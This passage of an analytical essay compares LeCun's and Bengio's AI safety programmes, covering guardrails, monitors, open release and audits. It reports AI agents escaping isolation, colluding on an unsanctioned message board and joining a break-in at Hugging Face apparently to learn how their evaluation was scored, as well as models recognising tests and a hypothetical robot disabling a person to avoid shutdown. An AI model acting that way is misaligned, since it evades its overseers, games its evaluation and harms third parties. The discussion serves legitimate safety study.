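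Switching the safeguards off was reasonable in these tests, because nobody can measure a model's hacking ability while a filter blocks the hacking. Better screening of the testers wouldn't have helped, but a test network with no physical route to the internet probably would have. This is the same remedy as unplugging the cable to the pumps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being tested by their own developer, OpenAI. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI then slowed its model development to overhaul its research and training systems.

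The first people to attach a planner to a strong new model tend to be its developer's staff and testers, and the rules for customers don't cover them. Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. Outside audits are the obvious control on insiders, but they depend on what insiders choose to show the auditors.

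*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers, who work at the independent evaluator METR, had only Anthropic's report as evidence. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing.

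Confidence based on models' limited capabilities weakens as the models improve, so the safeguards will have to be good enough before those limits stop being the main protection. A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This time the evaluators saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rested on redacted material. This is better than no audit, but readers have to take the central evidence on trust.

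### Open release or independent oversight

LeCun objects to most of these controls because they leave a few companies in charge. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a handful of firms own the assistants, those firms will influence what everybody reads, so he wants open models that people in any country can adapt to their own languages and values. He compares this to the need for a diverse press.

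Bengio also worries about concentrated power, but he would put whoever holds the strongest models under independent oversight, so that no company or government decides alone what to build and who may use it. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories governed jointly by several countries. He sees benefits in open release until a model is capable enough for a single user to do catastrophic damage with it.

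The Anthropic case gives LeCun some support. One company decides who qualifies for Mythos, and it also decided what the public could read of an audit of itself. The independent oversight Bengio wants would have to take at least the second decision away from the company. That oversight doesn't yet exist on the scale he describes, so restricting open models today would mostly strengthen existing developers.

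One argument for restriction is that a developer that keeps its weights private for a year can still publish them afterwards, but can't take them back once they're released. In the meantime, secure access for outside researchers could preserve much of the scientific benefit, though it wouldn't satisfy LeCun, whose concern is who controls the assistants that everyone uses.

LeCun expects defenders with good AI to outmatch attackers with bad AI. That is plausible at the water plant, even if a saboteur has the same world model as the engineers, because the engineers also control the sensors and valves and can cut off a login. It is less plausible where an attacker needs no access to anything the defenders control, as with a poison made from ordinary chemicals. An open world model that was good at planning water treatment could benefit every town, but if it were equally good at planning the poison,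 a town's control over its pumps would not help.

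## Why the two programmes divide the effort differently

LeCun's and Bengio's organisations both mainly do research on the models themselves rather than on who may use them, but their budgets are very different. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio's LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. LeCun's AMI Labs had raised roughly five times that amount, $1.03 billion, in March.

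### What each programme works on

Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero's new money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing from two Canadian data-centre firms. LawZero expects to spend the vast majority of its budget on computing. Governments will now supply most of its funds, though LawZero says it became a nonprofit to protect its safety work from market and government pressure.

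Bengio described two sets of experiments to Wiblin. In one, LawZero trains small models from scratch with its new objective and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it fine-tunes existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. The fine-tuned models don't have the mathematical guarantee, but they could show sooner whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable.

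Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that AMI Labs is building world models for industry. LeCun's 2022 paper has far more pages on training the world model than on the guardrail terms in the cost function, and AMI hasn't published a guardrail design. So his programme also puts most of its work into the world model, mainly to make it capable.

| Layer | LawZero | LeCun and AMI Labs |
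|---|---|---|
| World model | Rewritten training data and a new training objective | Learning to predict from video and other sensor data |
| Planner | An agent built on the Predictor, still at the research stage | Task costs and guardrail costs |
| Checks on actions | A guardrail for other companies' agents, the first planned use | Sandboxes and ordinary engineering |
| Access | Bengio argues for international oversight | LeCun argues for open models |

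The totals don't show how much either organisation spends on safety. A better chlorine forecast makes the plant's planner both safer and cheaper to run, and the accounts wouldn't show which benefit the money was for. The same is true of LawZero, because its honesty training is also supposed to make the Predictor more accurate.

### Common ground

Both designs separate prediction from choice and test predicted consequences against criteria that people can read. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. LeCun's planner compares plans using a cost function with fixed terms that its designers wrote.

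Neither man thinks that fine-tuning language models is enough. Bengio told Wiblin that patching them is a cat-and-mouse game that gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. LeCun considers language models "intrinsically unsafe", according to *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, French Tech Journal's account of his May 2026 interview with Jacob Effron. He sounded less severe in Seoul in October, when he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He may mean that fine-tuning is adequate for a chatbot but not for a system that acts.

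The designs may also become more alike. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent, which would get its choices by querying the Predictor. One possible query is how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose the plant's operator wants to cut tonight's costs, and the two outcomes are independent for any given schedule:

| Schedule | Chance of cutting costs | Chance of staying within the limit | Chance of both |
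|---|---|---|---|
| Steady dosing | 80% | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| One large dose | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

An agent that maximised the chance of both would choose the large dose, just as LeCun's planner did when the penalty was too low. A separate rule that safety must be at least 99% would exclude that schedule. Bengio gave the query only as an example, so LawZero's agent may well have such a rule. But then it would closely resemble a planner with a guardrail constraint.

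Bengio sees an advantage in using one model as both agent and guardrail, since the agent would then have no separate guardrail to outwit. That removes one reason for deception, but a blind spot in the model would affect both the plan and the check on it. LawZero's published guarantee doesn't cover this agent.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell were already arguing about the source of dangerous goals in 2019. LeCun had argued in a co-written *Scientific American* article that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. In the online discussion that followed, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot can disable that person, its best plan is to do so.

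When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they should be able to add new terms to the objective when the machine behaves badly in unforeseen ways. In his view, then, a dangerous goal is a mistake in an objective that somebody wrote.

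He explained OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in much the same way. He told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked and that many AI labs don't understand basic cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint about security that week.

Bengio puts more of the blame on training. In a September 2026 post, he writes that after reinforcement learning ends, a system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control of its surroundings help with almost any goal, so a system good at pursuing goals may do both without anyone asking. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and expects the resulting behaviour to become more severe as models improve unless developers change the training.

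The evidence from Hugging Face fits Bengio's account of the motive better. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI hadn't asked them to find that out, so it is hard to defend the claim that they did "exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun still has a good point about the sandbox, because a secure one would have stopped the attack whatever the motive.

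However, OpenAI's agents had learned from human text and from rewards, and LeCun's design depends much less on either, so he could be right about his own design even if he is wrong about those agents. Hidden goals could still enter through the learned critic or the fast policy that copies the planner, but nobody has built a version capable enough to test this.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give agents the full scoring rules in advance, so that breaking out no longer helped with the task, and count how many still tried to break out. If nearly all of them stopped, the assigned task would explain most of the behaviour. If many continued, that would suggest a habit or goal left over from training.

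If unwanted goals came only from written objectives, LawZero could drop consequence-invariance. It could then train the Predictor on the results of its own deployed forecasts, correct errors sooner, and move the effort saved into the guardrail and protection against misuse. LeCun's programme needs to check its critic and policy for hidden goals, and restrict what their training can reward, if prediction and planning can also produce such goals. LeCun would respond to a rogue agent by building a more secure box. Bengio and colleagues want training to leave the Predictor without preferences, and they contrast this with older plans to contain a finished superintelligence.

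### Writing the harms down

LeCun's reply to Russell assumes that people can identify each harm and add a term for it to the cost function, either beforehand or after something goes wrong. LeCun compared these terms to the laws and education that restrain people. But laws work partly because judges can apply broad words such as "negligence" to cases that legislators never imagined, and a fixed cost function has nobody to interpret its terms in new cases.

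LawZero also needs a list of harmful events. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event "an important and very difficult normative question" and leave it to people. Their advantage is that people can describe the event in an ordinary sentence. "The agent gains access to somebody else's computer without permission" covers many break-ins that its author never thought of. To turn the same rule into a cost function over a JEPA's representations, a designer would need a readout that recognises computers, ownership and permission.

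For many physical harms, a designer can set a limit and measure it directly, such as a maximum force in newtons for a robot arm near a person. Sending that rule through a language-based predictor would only add another source of error.

If people could list every serious harm in measurable terms, LawZero could use fixed limits and independent sensors for much of its guardrail, and its work on interpreting broad statements would matter mainly for science. If they can't do this even for an industrial robot, LeCun's cost function needs an honest component that can judge unfamiliar situations, something like LawZero's Predictor. His planner would also search for plans that this component wrongly approved, so his programme would have to put much of its effort into finding those errors.

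### Jet engines and the mountain road

LeCun often compares AI safety with the safety of jet engines. Engineers built turbojets, studied the failures and improved the design until passengers could cross oceans in twin-engine planes, without first proving that a turbojet could never fail. Cars also became safer one improvement at a time. In Seoul, LeCun said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over.

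The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, is a useful test of this comparison. Two Comets broke up in flight in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying the Comet, and the navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore. They found that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin, and this finding led to safer designs.

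That repair depended on conditions that AI developers may not have. People knew at once that the aircraft had crashed, whereas Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins. The fuselage in the tank failed much as it would have in flight, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Airlines could also ground every Comet, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

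The last point is awkward for LeCun, who favours both open release and learning from failures. He accepts the drawbacks of openness because he sees concentrated power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But each open release makes it harder to use the remedy that worked for the Comet.

Bengio's more basic objection is that people may not survive an early failure, and so could not learn from it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares AI development to driving his family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails and steep drops on both sides. A wrong turn might put the car in a ditch, from which they could recover, or send it over a cliff. He and LeCun took opposite sides at a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

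A rough calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose engineers have to learn from 50 serious failures before a technology becomes reliable, and each failure has an independent probability f of being irreversible. Then:

```
P(at least one irreversible failure) = 1 − (1 − f)^50

f = 0.01%  →   0.5%
f = 1%     →  39%
```

For jet engines, f, the share of failures that are unrecoverable, is practically zero, because the industry can still investigate even a terrible crash. LeCun's argument requires f to be tiny for AI as well, while Bengio's worry holds even if the great majority of failures are recoverable. Nobody knows what f is for AI. The incidents of 2026 were recoverable, which is somewhat reassuring, but even 50 recoverable failures in a row would be statistically compatible with an f of nearly 6%. They would also be weak evidence about more capable systems, whose failures Bengio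 expects to be worse.

LeCun's point about gradual progress is a partial reply. If capabilities grow slowly, small failures should give warning before large ones become possible, and OpenAI did slow its development after the Hugging Face attack. But people have to fix each failure before the next dangerous capability arrives. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, so there may be less time to do this.

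Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him. That is a strong reason to spend more on prevention, but it doesn't show that LawZero's method deserves the funding, since nobody has yet measured the two main numbers in its safety bound. He seems to accept this, because he argues for trying several approaches at once.

If every failure were recoverable, LawZero should put most of its effort into the fine-tuned version, release an imperfect guardrail soon and correct it as it misses things. Proving bounds on the Predictor in advance would not be worth the effort. If a few failures would be permanent, AMI should put much more effort into work before deployment, including building test environments and showing that its guardrails hold when the world model is wrong. The two programmes differ less in practice than the metaphors suggest, because Bengio also expects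 to build an early, imperfect system, and the safety standards that LeCun mentioned in Seoul would presumably apply before release, as they do for a new aircraft.

### Human text and sensor data

Bengio says Scientist AI can learn from mostly the same data as today's language models. People wrote that text to inform, persuade, flatter or sell, so LawZero needs contextualisation to separate what they said from what was true. He compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

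LeCun wants the model to learn from video and sensors. In April 2026 he said that AI systems built on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", as Brown University reported. That claim is too strong, since several companies already run robots on models that began as language models. But a camera records many things that people rarely write down, such as how a full hose moves when someone drags it.

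Sensor data reduces the problem of imitation without removing it. Unlike a chlorine sensor, a person in a video has motives, and a model may have to represent them to predict what happens next. But a video model that predicts a thief will take a wallet produces only a forecast, whereas a language model that continues a swindler's email produces more of the swindle. This protection disappears if developers train a robot's policy to copy people in recordings, which is a common way to teach robots.

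If the Predictor learned only from instruments, LawZero would have little use for contextualisation and could spend the effort on calibration and sensor faults. AMI would need its own version of LawZero's first step if its customers wanted to give their machines instructions or maintenance records in ordinary language. The system would have to treat an entry such as "Valve replaced on Tuesday" as a claim, because it might be false, or a contractor might have written it to get paid.

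### A monitor or a controller

The two programmes have different products in mind, which explains much of the remaining difference. LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a check on other companies' agents, and also as a research aid. When it announced a Gates Foundation grant, LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as one possible use. LeCun is aiming at robots and industrial systems. He said in Seoul that robots should be able to predict what comes next and so carry out actions they weren't trained for.

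LawZero can't rewrite the cost function of an agent that belongs to another company, and it may not know what goals training gave that agent. It can only estimate the harm from a proposed action and approve or block it. That decision depends on the estimate, so it makes sense for LawZero to put much of its effort into honesty. A monitor with hidden goals could be worse than none, because people would relax their other precautions.

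A robot controller has to choose an action many times a second, and stopping isn't always safe. Its designers control the planner, and many of the harms the robot can cause are collisions or spills that a sensor can detect. LeCun therefore has good reason to build safety into the planner's search, where the controller can still choose a safer movement.

If the two programmes swapped applications, each would need some of the other's safety work. If AMI used its planner to design medicines, a harmful side effect might take years to appear, and the cost function would have to score molecules unlike any in the records. AMI would need calibrated estimates of unfamiliar risks more than a faster planner. If LawZero's Predictor ran a town's water pumps, LawZero would need strict limits during the search and a safe fallback for when the guardrail blocked a command. LawZero's plan to build an agent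 will create some of these needs even if the agent never runs a water system.

LawZero also faces time pressure that AMI doesn't, because the agents it wants to monitor are already in use. According to Wiblin's summary, some critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late, since the leading models improve quickly and are so expensive to match. Training a Scientist AI as large as those models would take billions of dollars, which LawZero doesn't have even with its new grant. A smaller Predictor could still catch many harmful actions, but it might fail to identify what a much stronger agent was planning.

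Bengio thinks Scientist AI could eventually be more capable than today's models, because a system that learns causes should handle unfamiliar situations better. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing in the method if it worked that well. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already have. The mathematics came out in July 2026, but the comparison between small models would be better evidence. If Scientist AI does well there, a large developer could pay for the full-scale version. If it does worse, LawZero will have a stronger case for spending on sandboxes and independent limits, which don't require its monitor to be as capable as the agent.
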